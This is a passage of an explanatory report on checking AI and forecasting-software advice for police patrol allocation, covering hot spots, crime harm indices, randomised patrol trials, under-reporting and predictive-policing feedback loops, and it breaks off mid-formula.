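# Checking whether AI advice on police patrol allocation serves stated public-safety goals

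## How police patrol is allocated and where AI gives advice

Patrol allocation means deciding where, when and for how long police officers patrol, and what they do there. Every force makes this decision daily, with fewer officers than it would like. In England and Wales, the share of people who say they never see police on foot patrol in their area rose from 25% in 2010/11 to 54% in 2024/25, according to the policing White Paper that the UK government published in January 2026. Traditionally, sergeants used their experience to judge where trouble was likely and sent extra officers there. Software now helps by forecasting crime, and commanders can also ask a general AI system where to send patrols. Checking this advice means asking whether following it would bring a force closer to its stated goals, such as reducing violence. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which police changed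 patrols in some places but not in others.

The choice of place matters because crime clusters, a pattern so reliable that criminologists call it the "law of crime concentration". A hot spot is a very small area, such as a street segment or a cluster of addresses, with a large share of a city's crime. A 2021 study by Collazos and colleagues, re-analysed in *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026), ranked 37,055 street segments in Medellín, Colombia, by past crime and labelled roughly the top 3%, 967 segments, as hot spots. If police spread officers evenly over the city, the officers would spend nearly all their time outside these hot spots. Such clusters also tend to last, according to the review of earlier research in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), so last year's crime map is of some use this year.

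### The five parts of a recommendation

It helps to split any patrol recommendation, such as "patrol the station area more," into five parts: the place, the time, the dosage (the amount of police time a place receives), the activity, and the expected result.

Each part can be right or wrong separately. An adviser may pick the right street, such as a row of bars where people get hurt after midnight, but send officers at noon. Or the place and hour may be right but the dosage too low, such as a two-minute drive past. Officers who are in the right place for the right length of time can search passers-by, talk to bar staff or sit in the car, and there is no reason to expect the same result from each. The expected result states what will change, by how much and by when. Without it, the advice contains no prediction that can be checked against later events.

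The Medellín study shows how precisely patrol can be allocated. The researchers randomly chose 384 of the 967 hot spots for extra patrol from May to November 2015. The plan raised patrol time per chosen hot spot from about an hour a day to at least 105 minutes, in seven 15-minute visits.

Real announcements are usually less specific. In April 2026 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, shared a map of knife crime with the 27 forces whose areas account for 90% of knife crime in England and Wales. The UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* covers place and time, describing areas as small as 0.1 square kilometres and a method that can also identify the times when knife crime occurs. The plan combines more patrols with new cameras, live facial recognition and knife arches (walk-through metal detectors). For dosage, it gives a budget of over £26 million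 but not the number of hours per area. The expected result is to halve knife crime nationally within a decade, which nobody could use to judge whether a given street had received the right patrol.

### Two kinds of adviser

Forecasting software divides a city into map cells, estimates how much crime each cell will have in a coming period, and ranks the cells. The simplest way to build such a list is to count recorded crimes, meaning offences entered in police records, whether the public reported them or officers discovered them. Safer Streets' *scaling up* (2025), from a British project, describes one version of this method. It lays a grid of hexagons, 200 metres to a side, over the whole country and counts the recorded crimes in each cell over rolling windows of one, three and twelve months. It keeps the top 0.1% of cells for each window, then ranks places by how often they were in that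 top group over three years. The analyst chooses the cut-off, which was about 3% in Medellín, so the number of "hot spots" in a city depends partly on how long a list the police can use.

Commercial products do more than count past crimes. According to R Street, a US think tank, PredPol, for years the most widely used American product, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary raises the risk of others nearby, and marked boxes roughly 500 feet across. It set its parameters from the previous 180 days of crime data and updated them constantly, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). The law professor Andrew Ferguson described two other early designs at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). One, a "patrol management system", combined past crime with season, day of the week, holidays and sporting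 events to produce colour-coded zones for allocating patrols. The other looked for overlapping physical risks, such as petrol stations open late at night, and proposed changes to the place itself.

These tools mainly supply a place and a time. The aftershock tool came with brief advice to patrol the box or leave a police car in it, and it could log how long officers stayed, but the force decided the rest. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at the same workshop, called the police response even more essential than the prediction.

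A language model, by contrast, is a program trained on very large collections of text that answers written questions in prose. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) expect most police tools of this kind to use general commercial models, rarely with any further training on police material. A commander could paste in last month's incidents, list the officers on duty and ask where to send them on Friday night. The reply could cover all five parts and give a reason for each, but it need not contain a forecast in the strict sense. The model may have calculated something from the incidents, or it may have produced the sort of thing people generally write about patrol, and the prose can look much the same either way.

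Some researchers have combined the two. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) describes CriX, a system that looks up social and economic figures such as literacy and income, matches them to crime hot spots, and writes an explanation of the pattern for policymakers. CriX is a research framework that mainly explains why crime is high in an area, so an officer would still have to work out what to do about it.

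### Who uses them

Forecasting and mapping are routine in the United States. *Permanent and transitory crime risk* reports that police departments there now identify hot spots almost exclusively by computation. Prediction sold as a separate product has fared less well. PredPol began as a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and a university, but Los Angeles dropped it in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica, and SoundThinking, a larger police-technology firm, later took over its clients and now sells prediction as part of a wider suite. R Street regards this bundling as the general trend. Bundling makes the advice harder to check, because a forecast inside a larger product is harder to isolate and test.

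American police use language models mostly for writing. The National Policing Institute, a US research organisation, polled 217 attendees at a conference of the body that accredits police agencies. Of these, 38% said their agency used AI, and another 32% said theirs was testing or evaluating it. The uses participants named were emails, press releases, talking points and other communications, according to the institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026). The same article advises treating an area flagged by a patrol tool as one input beside officers' knowledge and residents' views, but it gives no example of a department that uses a language model to flag areas. Watford's *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (2026) also describes American departments using AI to draft reports and to sort video and other evidence.

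The closest example to patrol allocation comes from an April 2026 meeting of 13 agencies, mostly from the West Coast. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that crime analysis and support for staffing and scheduling were among the uses that interested them most. Scheduling determines how many officers are on shift, but not where they go. Of the agencies, 83% had formally deployed at least one AI tool, but this figure can't be generalized to American policing because attendance was by invitation and Microsoft funded and hosted the event.

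Britain has better inventories. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) identified 58 AI tools from public documents and interviews. Hot-spot prediction was among those in use at the early stages of criminal justice, community policing and intelligence. Language models were being trialled for other work: witness statements, translation, transcription, summaries and interview questions. By 2026 the count had reached 70 tools, of which 27 were live and around 34 were at trial or pilot stage, according to Northumbria University, which leads the project. Statewatch's *England and Wales* reports that 19 of the 70 can combine data to enrich it or make predictions, and 28 can generate new content.

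Official plans show the same pattern. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists handling evidence, identifying suspects and missing people, running control rooms and doing back-office work as the most promising uses, but not patrol allocation. Patrol allocation is also missing from the first-year priorities of PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing. Those priorities do include a "full exploration" of Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant, which an officer could ask about patrol. Separately, in August 2025 the UK government asked innovators for an interactive map that would predict where knife crime is likely to occur, so that police and their partners could direct resources there.

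Outside these two countries, Dubai has one of the more complete systems on record. Ali (2026), in *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time*, saw a demonstration in November 2026. The platform follows live emergency reports, recommends routes and waiting positions for patrol cars, and suggests new boundaries when a busy car would leave its area uncovered. It also finds places with repeated fights or thefts, where officers can plan extra patrols. The platform supports a target of reaching emergencies within three minutes, and response time is one of the main measures of its performance. Ali describes a mapping system that makes recommendations, and does not mention a commander consulting a language model.

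Documented use of language models for patrol allocation is therefore rare. None of these polls, inventories and reports identifies a force that lets one decide, or help decide, where officers patrol. It is less clear how rare actual use is. Calder and colleagues list 15 police tasks for language models and patrol is not among them, but they were studying how legal cases progress and left out general administrative work, so the omission is only weak evidence that police don't use the models for patrol. Taka and colleagues warn that their map is incomplete, and the British government's promised public register of police AI did not yet exist when the government published its June 2026 factsheet. One participant at the American meeting said of officers and AI that "They may not be using it with anybody's approval. But they are using it". Some sergeants probably already ask a chatbot where to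 send patrols on a Friday night, and no inventory would record that use.

### Why the advice is hard to check

Suppose a police chief can either concentrate officers around the station or send them to the market. The chief chooses the station, and the city has 50 serious assaults over the next month. That was the better plan if the market plan would have led to 60 assaults, but not if it would have led to 45. Because the market plan wasn't used that month, no amount of data about the month can show how many assaults that plan would have led to.

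The treatment effect of an intervention is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If Y(1) is the number of assaults on a street with extra patrol and Y(0) is the number on the same street over the same weeks without it, the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of these numbers. The previous month's count is a poor substitute for the other, because crime also changes with factors such as the weather and school holidays. It is especially poor for hot spots, because police tend to pick a street just after an unusually bad spell, when the count would often have dropped anyway.

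A randomised trial gets round this by comparing groups of streets rather than studying a single one. Researchers take a large group of similar places and randomly choose which of them get the intervention. Random selection doesn't favour streets that were about to improve, so with enough places the two groups should be alike on average in everything except the patrol, and the difference between their outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. In Medellín, the trial compared 384 treated hot spots with 583 others. The Metropolitan Police placed restrictions on the random selection, so some streets had a better chance of extra patrol than others, and analysts have to correct for that before they compare the groups.

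The Medellín trial compared extra patrol with usual patrol, so the untreated hot spots still had police. This is the comparison a chief needs. As Ratcliffe put it at the National Academies workshop, "The comparison point is not no policing." AI advice has to work better than the force's current method, which may be a sergeant's hunch or a decent pin map. Few studies have tested forecasting software this way. A 2024 review found 161 studies of place-based prediction, but only six were randomised field tests that also checked whether crime had moved elsewhere.

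Even a sound comparison can use the wrong measure. A proxy target is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the goal people care about. Dubai's response time is a proxy if the goal is that fewer people get hurt. Forecasting software usually uses recorded crime as its proxy, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* uses PredPol to show that where a force puts its officers affects how much crime it measures. A proxy can work well as long as it moves with the goal, but it becomes a problem when a system finds ways to improve the proxy without advancing the goal.

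### An invented case

Suppose a police chief wants to cut serious violence by 10% within a year without lowering residents' trust in the police. The chief has 40 officer-hours of patrol to allocate each day and asks an AI system for a plan. The system proposes patrolling the 20 map cells with the most forecast recorded crime and frequently stopping pedestrians there.

| Part | What the AI proposes | What the chief still has to find out |
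|---|---|---|
| Place | The 20 cells with the most forecast recorded crime | Whether serious violence happens in those cells, and whether patrol would prevent it |
| Time | Nothing | Which days and hours |
| Dosage | Nothing | How to divide the 40 hours, and how long each visit should last |
| Activity | Frequent stops of pedestrians | What the stops do to violence, and what they do to trust |
| Expected result | Nothing | How far violence would fall compared with present patrol, and what would happen to trust |

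The chief can at least estimate the dosage. An even split gives each cell two officer-hours a day. If officers patrol alone, each cell can get the 105 minutes of the Medellín trial, with 15 minutes left for travel. If they patrol in pairs, each cell gets one hour of police presence, about what Medellín's hot spots had before the trial. Giving every cell 105 minutes with paired officers would take 70 officer-hours a day. The chief has 40, enough for eleven cells.

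## Turning a public-safety goal into a measure of harm

Most police goals need to be specified more fully before anyone can score advice against them. The British government's aim of halving knife crime within a decade has a number and a deadline, but "knife crime" could mean stabbings, robberies at knifepoint or simply carrying a blade. A force that searches more people might see fewer stabbings but record more carrying, and the definition would determine whether that counted as progress. The national total could also halve while knife crime in one town got worse. The aim also doesn't limit how many people officers may search or scan to achieve it.

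Other goals are less precise. In *Policing Vision 2025*, Britain's police chiefs and elected police commissioners committed the service to focusing on "high harm" offences, as Ashby notes in *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity* (2017). A chief with one spare patrol can't tell from that phrase whether a street with four robberies a month has more harm than a street with ten burglaries. If the chief asks an AI system where to send the patrol, the system has to compare the harm somehow, and the chief may never learn how it did so.

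### How a harm index works

A harm index is a crime total that weights each offence by its seriousness:

H = Σ w_k n_k

Here n_k is the number of offences of type k in an area over a chosen period, and w_k is the weight of one such offence. An analyst lists the offence types that the goal covers, counts each type, multiplies each count by its weight and adds the results. If a robbery has a weight of 365 and a home burglary has a weight of 19, a street with two robberies and ten home burglaries scores 2 × 365 + 10 × 19 = 920.

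Only the ratios between weights affect how areas rank, because doubling every weight doubles every area's score. An ordinary crime count is a harm index with every weight set to 1, so a force that uses one instead of choosing weights in effect treats a murder as no more harmful than a shoplifting.

### Where the weights come from

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index weights each offence using sentencing guidelines for England and Wales. The weight is the number of days in prison that the guideline sets as a starting point for an adult with no previous convictions, before the judge considers aggravating or mitigating factors. Murder starts at 15 years, or 5,475 days. For lesser offences, the index converts community sentences and fines into days of work. According to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?*, starting points measure the offence,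 whereas actual sentences also depend heavily on the offender's record. The Metropolitan Police already use the index to rank people suspected of violence against women and girls, but not to rank places.

*The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) leaves out offences that police discover themselves. This rule matters a good deal for patrol because drug trafficking has the same weight as robbery. Without the rule, a patrol that caught one dealer would appear to have added as much harm as a mugging.

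The Office for National Statistics, which publishes an official Crime Severity Score, uses the sentences that courts actually passed. It considered the guidelines but found too many gaps in them. The formula in ONS (2016) is:

weight = (custody rate × average prison sentence in days) + (community order rate × equivalent days) + (fine rate × average fine ÷ £88)

The £88 is an assumed day's earnings, and a community order counts as 8, 15 or 30 days depending on its level. Suppose that for some offence 30% of sentences are prison terms averaging 600 days, 50% are high-level community orders and 20% are fines averaging £440. The offence's weight is 180 + 15 + 1 = 196.

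Canada's official index uses a simpler method, weighting each offence by the share of convicted people who go to prison multiplied by their average sentence. *Crime Severity Index* (2023) gives a weight of 466 for robbery (72.9% × 640 days) and 12 for disturbing the peace (42.9% × 28 days). *Understanding and using the police-reported Crime Severity Index* (Moreau) gives weights of over 8,200 for murder and 29 for property theft.

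Harm scores and plain crime counts often move together nationally. ONS found their national trends so similar over 14 years that the score added little. They differ more in smaller areas. In Nottinghamshire, the crime rate rose by 5% between the years ending March 2013 and March 2016, while the severity score rose by 30%, because recorded violent and sexual offences went up and common thefts went down. Some of that rise probably came from better recording after critical inspections.

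The remaining approach assigns a monetary cost to each crime. *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026) adds up spending in anticipation of crime (such as burglar alarms), the consequences of crime (stolen property, physical and emotional harm, lost work, health care) and police and court spending in response. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026) updates these figures with newer police costs. The table shows the costs beside the two British sentence-based weights, as Ashby compiled them in 2017, though the offence categories don't match exactly.

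| Offence | Cambridge index (days) | Official severity score (days) | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 5,475 | 7,979 | £3,832,980 |
| Robbery of a person | 365 | 746 | £10,850 |
| Assault with injury | 19 | 184 | £15,880 |
| Burglary of a home | 19 | 438 | £7,710 |
| Theft of a vehicle | 5 | 124 | £19,510 |

The Cambridge index gives an assault with injury and a home burglary the same weight. The official score gives the burglary more than twice the weight of the assault, while the cost estimates put the assault at about twice the cost of the burglary. Vehicle theft costs more than robbery in these estimates because £13,830 of its total is the value of the vehicle, so a chief who mainly wants fewer injuries shouldn't use the cost totals without adjusting them.

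Ashby suggests several reasons why actual sentences differ from the guidelines. Some offences attract persistent offenders, whose records lengthen their sentences. Others tend to have features that make them worse, as when burglars trick their way into vulnerable people's homes. These features can affect the actual sentence but not the guideline starting point. Courts also see an unusual sample of some crimes, because police handle many minor shopliftings with a fixed penalty. Ashby finds no reason to prefer one index over the other and would like researchers and police to agree on one.

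Money costs cover a limited list of offences, so an analyst can easily give a missing offence a weight of zero. In *Impact evaluation and economic benefit analysis of a domestic violence and abuse UK police intervention*, harassment without violence has a Cambridge weight of 10 days and a cost of £0, while common assault has a weight of 1 day and a cost of £5,930. The costs are also averages over all crimes, including unreported ones, so an analyst has to scale up recorded crime counts before applying the costs to them. Haslam and colleagues give multipliers of 2.02 for robbery and 2.17 for home burglary.

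### Two areas that swap places

Suppose the chief from the earlier example is choosing between the station and the market. Last year the station area had 12 robberies and 20 home burglaries. The market area had 4 robberies and 40 burglaries, mostly in the flats around it.

| | Station | Market | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded offences | 32 | 44 | Market |
| Cambridge index | 4,760 | 2,220 | Station |
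| Official severity score | 17,712 | 20,504 | Market |
| Cost, with multipliers | £598,000 | £757,000 | Market |

The market has more crime, but the station has more than twice as much harm on the Cambridge index. The market ranks higher again on the official score, although both indices measure seriousness in days of imprisonment.

The station has 8 more robberies and the market has 20 more burglaries, so the station ranks first only if a robbery weighs more than 2.5 times as much as a burglary. The ratio is about 19 in the Cambridge index, 1.7 in the official score and 1.3 when harm is measured in money. Statistics Canada's *Examples of weights for the Crime Severity Index* lists the original Canadian weights as 583 for robbery and 187 for breaking and entering. That ratio of 3.1 would put the station first, even though these weights, like the official British ones, come from sentences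 that courts passed.

The choice of index also changes the results with real data. Ashby applied both British indices to recorded crime in 2015–16. The West Midlands had the third-highest harm per resident of any police area on the Cambridge index and the 17th-highest on the official score. Home burglary made up 2.1% of all harm on the Cambridge index and 16.1% on the official score. If the government had distributed a quarter of its police grant according to harm, the choice of index would have changed the annual funding of 33 of the 43 forces by more than £1 million each.

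It is worth working out the break-even ratio before scoring AI advice against a harm index, and checking whether published weights fall on both sides of it. If they do, the data can't show which area has more harm until someone decides how many burglaries are as bad as one robbery. That decision belongs to the chief, or to whoever elects or appoints the chief, but an AI system that recommends the station without raising the question has already made it for them.

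### The Indianapolis experiment

*The Indianapolis Harmspot Policing Experiment*, by Carter, Mohler and colleagues, reports a 100-day trial in the summer of 2019 that directed patrol by a harm score. The researchers ranked the city's 78 patrol beats by the estimated cost of the previous two years' harm and paired beats that were next to each other in the ranking. In each pair, they randomly assigned one beat to harm-based patrol and the other to patrol based on violent crime.

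Software used the same aftershock idea as PredPol, on whose board Mohler sat, to estimate λ, the expected rate of each type of event in each map cell. In the harm beats, the software scored cell g at time t as:

S_g(t) = Σ c_m λ_g,m(t)

This is the same harm formula, but it uses forecasts instead of counts, and the weights, c_m, are dollar costs. The costs ran from $3,523 for a theft to $41,247 for a rape. They also covered vehicle crashes ($7,864), suicide attempts ($5,251) and drug overdoses ($3,922), which have no sentencing guidelines. In the crime beats, the software added up the forecast rates of simple assault, aggravated assault and robbery without weighting them. Every three hours it picked the top three cells in each beat, and officers visited them between emergency calls, usually for about ten minutes.

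Officers also did different things in the two groups. In the harm beats they parked a marked car at crash-prone spots 2,227 times, made 337 vehicle patrols and 499 foot patrols with leaflets about the programme, and handed out 918 leaflets about drug treatment. In the crime beats they made 2,764 vehicle patrols and 215 foot patrols. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the harm score from the effect of what officers did when they arrived.

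On average, each visit to a "harmspot" was associated with $38.60 less harm in that cell during the three-hour window, and each visit to a crime hot spot with about $50 more. The difference of about $89 was statistically significant (p = 0.03, or 0.04 after adjusting for the random assignment of whole beats), but the test covers only this difference. If the estimates for the two groups are roughly independent, the published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval for the harmspot estimate from a reduction of about $92 to an increase of about $15, so the harmspot visits may have had no effect.

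Violent crime fell relative to the crime hot spots (p = 0.04). The trial found no clear difference in property crime, overdoses or crashes, even though most of the visits aimed to prevent crashes. Carter and colleagues think officers may have noticed minor collisions that would otherwise have gone unreported. They multiply the $38.60 saving per visit by the number of patrol visits in the harm beats to get a total saving of $118,232, but point out that this isn't money the police could spend.

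The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* rates the study "very rigorous" and its effects mixed. That rating seems too high for the dollar estimate. The researchers randomised whole beats, but the trial was too small to detect differences between them. They instead related harm in each cell to the number of visits it received, and officers chose which of the three cells to visit and when. The $50 of extra harm per visit in the crime hot spots looks more like officers going where trouble already was, or recording more of it once there, than like patrol causing harm. The same behaviour could have distorted the figure for harmspots. The experiment shows that a force can use a harm score to direct patrols, but it is weak evidence that doing so reduces harm.

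### Objections to harm scores

Critics object that sentences reflect politics as well as harm. ONS accepts this and cites a 2015 law that set a minimum prison sentence for a second conviction for carrying a knife or other offensive weapon. Such a law can raise the weight of knife carrying even if the harm from it hasn't increased. Canada's weight for robbery has fallen from 583 to 466 while its weight for murder has risen from 7,042 to over 8,200, so a murder now counts as much as nearly 18 robberies, up from 12. Some weights are conventions. At the 2026 minimum wage, the lowest fines would convert to about 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4 days of work, but the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing keeps them at 1, 2 and 3, partly to keep fines clearly below community orders and partly so that forces don't have to change their databases.

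Defenders of sentence-based weights reply that parliaments set sentencing law on the public's behalf, so a change in the law is a change in how seriously the public takes a crime. *Crime Severity Index* explicitly argues that the weights should therefore change too. This is a decent argument about how to set weights in the long run, but it doesn't help a chief whose score improves halfway through the year because courts became more lenient. Fixing the weights before a plan starts and keeping them until it ends would avoid this problem. The Sentencing Academy's *Technical Appendix Plotting Sentence Severity and Crime Seriousness* (2026) uses fixed weights, the official British ones based on sentences from 2011 to 2015, so that later changes in sentencing can't alter its measure of seriousness. Weights that old may no longer match what people think, but the drift over a one-year plan should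 be small.

Rare, serious crimes cause a different problem by making the score fluctuate. If offences occur independently at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of H, its typical chance variation, is √(Σ w_k² n_k), with n_k now the average count. For the station area, chance alone would move a plain count of 32 offences by about 18% from year to year. It would move the Cambridge score by about 27%, because the score depends mostly on 12 robberies. If the area also averages one homicide every ten years, the figure rises to about 40%. Real crime comes in bursts, so the true variation is probably larger, and a 10% reduction could not be distinguished from chance.

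Weighting crimes by their estimated cost makes this problem worse. One homicide counts as much as 15 robberies in the Cambridge index, but about 350 in the cost estimates. Carter and colleagues dropped homicide and arson from their score because both were too rare. This made the score more stable but left out the most serious harm in the city.

The jump reflects a real difference in harm, since a murder is much worse than a burglary. It becomes misleading when someone treats one murder more or fewer as evidence about a patrol plan. To avoid this, a force can add up scores over many areas and longer periods. It can also report homicides separately and score the plan on more frequent violence, such as robberies and serious assaults. If a plan looks good only with homicide included, or only without it, the result probably depends on a few homicides.

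Weights also apply to whole categories of crime, so a burglary counts the same whether the family was away or at home and terrified. Ashby concedes this about both British indices but still considers them better than an unweighted count. That seems right for choosing between patrol areas, as long as the ranking stays the same under a different index.

### Harm that policing causes

None of these indices has a weight for an unjustified search, a wrongful arrest or an injury caused by an officer, unless somebody records it as a crime. Statistics Canada also warns that its index does not consider how different groups may experience harm and discrimination. A patrol plan can therefore lower H while leaving many people worse off. Naftel (2025) reports in *Can Policing Increase Participation?* that earlier research has found that involuntary contact with police can harm people and discourage them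 from taking part in politics, but policing can also reassure people and control crime, so the overall effect of heavy policing is unclear.

One way to include this harm is to treat it as a cost and add it to the score:

H_total = Σ w_k n_k + Σ v_j p_j

Here p_j is the number of police actions of type j, such as stops, and v_j is the average harm each one does. Choosing v_j is difficult, but a break-even calculation helps here too. Suppose one plan prevents five robberies with 400 extra stops, and another prevents four with no extra stops. On the Cambridge index, the extra robbery prevented is worth 365 points. The first plan is better only if each extra stop does less than 365 ÷ 400, or about 0.9 points of harm on average, which is slightly less than the index gives an offence punished with the lowest fine. A chief may not know how much harm to assign to a stop, but can probably say whether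 it is more or less than that.

Adding up harms doesn't account for who bears them. Enough prevented robberies can outweigh any number of stops, even if all the stops fall on the same few hundred young men, and many people would reject that result.

With a limit, the force instead looks for the plan with the lowest H among those that stay within certain bounds, such as a maximum number of stops or a maximum gap between the stop rates of different ethnic groups. A plan that exceeds a limit is rejected, however much it would reduce crime. The chief who wants to cut serious violence "without lowering residents' trust" has already set a limit, but without a number. It needs one because surveys are imprecise. Indianapolis polled about 1,000 residents before its experiment and about 1,000 after. With samples of that size, a change of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to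 chance, so a force that only looks for a statistically significant fall in trust could miss a real one. It is safer to name the largest fall the force would accept and require the survey to rule out anything bigger.

The third option is to report the harm as a separate result, as Carter and colleagues did with arrests and use of force. Compared with visits to crime hot spots, visits to harmspots were associated with an arrest rate 2.2 times as high for white people and about 1.5 times as high for Black people. The difference between those two ratios was not statistically significant, and neither was any change in use of force. Reporting results separately avoids having to assign a value to an arrest, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results. Carter and colleagues called the extra arrests "unfortunate", since officers had been told to favour services over enforcement, but still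 concluded that the approach was promising.

The arrest figures also show that the choice of weights affects who gets policed. Patrols based on violent crime had more contact with Black residents, and counting crashes and overdoses as harm shifted contact towards white residents. The researchers caution that this may be specific to Indianapolis. Another approach is to change which places qualify for patrol. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) predict both temporary and chronic hot spots and make equity an explicit objective alongside effectiveness. Temporary hot spots move, so extra patrol there is less likely to fall on the same residents every month.

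For most forces, limits seem the best choice for harms they would be ashamed to accept in exchange for other gains. Separate reporting seems best for any of these harms that they can't yet measure well enough to limit. Software can optimise a single combined score, but that score hides the most contestable judgement inside v_j.

The chief in the invented case could aim to reduce the Cambridge-weighted total of publicly reported robberies and serious assaults over twelve months by 10% compared with what present patrol would have produced. The chief would fix the weights in advance and report homicides separately. Stops would have to stay at or below last year's number, in total and for each ethnic group, and the chief would reject the plan if surveys couldn't rule out a fall in trust of more than five points. The AI system's proposal to stop pedestrians frequently in 20 map cells would probably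 exceed the limit on stops, whatever its effect on violence.

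## What recorded crime misses and how patrol changes it

The chief in the invented case now has weights, a period and a set of limits, but the counts still come from police records, which leave out many offences. An offence is recorded only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it, and the police then decide it was a crime. They also decide which type of crime to enter.

Victims or witnesses make around 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). It also cites research from Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all. Streets with the same number of burglaries could therefore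 have very different numbers on record.

Victim surveys give the best estimates of how much crime goes unreported. Interviewers ask a random sample of people which crimes they have suffered and whether the police heard about them. The table gives the American rates from *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025).

| Offence | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
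| Vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

Robbery victims almost certainly didn't change their reporting habits that much in a year. In 2024 the survey's statisticians tested a new questionnaire on half the sample, so the published 2024 rates come from only half the usual number of households. The crime analyst Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, thinks the smaller sample most likely explains the jump in reporting of serious violence. For every 100 reported robberies, an analyst would estimate 236 actual robberies using the 2023 rate and 136 using the 2024 rate.

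For England and Wales, the multipliers in the Home Office cost estimates imply that police record about 50% of robberies and 46% of home burglaries. These figures cover both reporting and recording, so they aren't directly comparable with the American ones.

### How patrol changes the count

Recorded crime in an area is the true number of offences multiplied by the chance that each one reaches the records:

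R = C × p, where p = r + (1 − r)d

r is the chance that someone reports an offence, and d is the chance that officers discover an offence nobody reported. The formula assumes that police record every offence they learn about. Patrol can lower C by preventing offences, but it can also raise p by helping officers discover more offences.

Suppose two areas, East and West, each have 100 offences a month, and the public reports 40 in each. Officers patrol only East, where they discover 10 of the 60 unreported offences. The records contain 50 offences in East and 40 in West. If the force sends next month's patrol to the area with more recorded crime, the officers return to East and find another 10. The monthly count stays at 50 to 40 for as long as the force follows this rule, and nobody could tell from the records alone that both areas have the same number of offences.

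If the force instead splits its patrol in proportion to last month's records, East gets 56% of it. Officers then discover about 5.6 offences in East and 4.4 in West, which brings the recorded totals to 45.6 and 44.4. The following month's split is almost even because the public reports the same number of crimes in both areas. Forecasting software usually picks a fixed number of top-ranked cells, which is closer to the first rule.

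Discovery can also hide a patrol's success. Suppose the patrol in East prevents 10 of the 100 offences. The public reports 40% of the remaining 90, which is 36, and officers discover a sixth of the other 54, which is 9. Recorded crime is 45, up from 40 before the patrol began, although true crime fell by 10%. The patrol would have to prevent more than 20 offences before recorded crime fell below 40. Until then, an AI system that had recommended the patrol would appear to have given bad advice. Counting only public reports, which fell from 40 to 36, shows the correct 10% fall, provided that people keep reporting at the same rate.

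d depends heavily on the offence. Officers rarely come across a burglary in progress, but they find more drug possession the more time they spend looking for it. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, reports that after New York's police changed their strategy in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose about 21-fold, from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Such arrests by the housing police rose from none to 3,769, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. Changes in how much marijuana New Yorkers carried, or where they carried it, are unlikely to explain shifts this large.

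### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac published the best-known study of this feedback loop in 2016. They chose drug offences because they could compare police records with health surveys, which measure drug use independently. They applied a national survey to a synthetic population of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each 150-metre square. They then fed police reports of drug crime from 2010 and 2011 into PredPol's published algorithm.

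Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the police reports clustered in West Oakland and Fruitvale, whose residents were mostly non-white and poor. The algorithm reproduced the police pattern. Isaac reports that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The American Mathematical Society notes in its account of the study that this disparity appeared even without feedback. Lum and Isaac then gave police an extra 20% chance of discovering crimes in the targeted squares. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the squares it had already chosen.

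Critics pointed out that people don't always take drugs at home. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum and Isaac worked, replies that about 65% of the reports concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. That defence is only partly convincing, because drug complaints may come mainly from places where people deal or use drugs in the street, and a map of users' homes can't show where those places are. However, the feedback result holds without the map, as long as the algorithm uses the crimes police discover as data and police discover more crime where they are sent.

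### A proof that the loop can run away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically how far such a loop can go. Their model has one officer, two areas called A and B, and an urn of coloured balls that represents the crime data. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn and crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is:

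n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

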